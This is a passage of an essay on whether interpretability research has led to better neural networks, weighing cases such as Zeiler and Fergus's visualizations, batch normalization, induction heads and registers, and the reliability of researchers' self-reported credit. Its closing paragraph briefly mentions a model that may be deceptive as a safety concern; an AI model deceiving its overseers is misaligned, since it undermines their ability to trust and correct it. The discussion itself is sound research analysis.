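Every method has unpublished failures, including trial and error. Zeiler and Fergus provide a rare, small sample of trial-and-error results. They tried ten variants of AlexNet and ZFNet with missing or resized layers. Only one had a lower top-5 error than the network it came from, and its gain was about a third of the redesign's. But they removed layers mainly to find out which ones mattered, so most of the variants were not serious attempts to improve the network, and a researcher tuning for accuracy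 would have chosen better ones.

CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook on AI safety, says that interpretability tools rarely give insights that practitioners can act on, especially in industry. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time. If both are right, successes may also be few partly because few people were looking for them. The rate of success per researcher remains unknown.

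*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes a proposal to judge interpretability by measurable results on practical tasks. It argues that the work that survives will be whatever beat the alternatives on those tasks, whether or not it produced any understanding. Batch normalization fits this description well.

Published successes are enough to show that inspection can help, as the comparisons for registers and query-key normalization do. Potts says he could greatly extend his list of examples, but more successes would not show how often inspection fails.

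### Who gives the credit

Most of what is known about how these changes originated comes from the people who made them. Zeiler and Fergus were introducing a visualization method, so they had reason to emphasize its usefulness. Even honest researchers may misremember which of several clues led to an idea.

Researchers may also credit earlier work with less than later accounts suggest. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the sentence in which H3's designers credit the work on induction heads with inspiring an informal sketch of how a two-layer attention model can solve the associative-recall task. The sentence concerns a transformer, not the H3 layer, so it alone does not show that the layer came from interpretability.

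Self-reported credit can also understate the role of interpretability, which makes it unreliable in both directions. Segerie notes that the paper on faster text generation used a method very similar to the logit lens without citing it. The researchers may have absorbed the idea and forgotten its source, or discovered it independently.

Other evidence can make up for some of this. Publication dates show whether an idea was already available, as with the initialization advice from 1998. Experiments can test whether a diagnosis explains an improvement, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they added shifting noise to normalized networks. Neither kind of evidence depends on the inventors' memories, and in both cases it weakened the popular account.

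### What counts as interpretability

The participants in this debate mean very different things by interpretability, so Potts and Segerie disagree less about the history than their conclusions suggest. Potts includes informal study of how networks learn and behave. Nearly every improvement counts under that definition, because hardly anyone changes a network without first studying its behaviour. Segerie is concerned with large models such as GPT and doubts whether even a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations should count.

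A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* drew a more useful distinction between broad and mechanistic interpretability. Broad interpretability uses information other than a model's inputs and outputs to predict or describe its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. The commenter considered the broad field clearly important but thought there was not yet a strong case that the mechanistic part was useful.

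This boundary includes a plot of activation variance and excludes an error curve, but it still covers two kinds of knowledge: why a type of network trains well or badly, and what a particular trained network has learned. Xavier initialization, He initialization and query-key normalization all concern how well networks train. The account of induction heads and most of the deconvnet pictures concern what a network has learned.

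Potts could fairly reply that researchers often need both. Darcet and colleagues combined them in their work on registers, which a strict division would split between separate fields. Zeiler and Fergus likewise used pictures of learned filters to diagnose a sampling problem.

The distinction still matters for safety. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is deceptive has to understand what it has learned, and knowing that its gradients are the right size won't help. Most of the well-supported improvements in the table came from studying how networks train, so they are weak evidence that research on what networks have learned will produce better models, and equally weak evidence that publishing it would speed up capabilities. Registers are the clearest example of an improvement that did come from such research, and they mainly helped models find objects in photographs.
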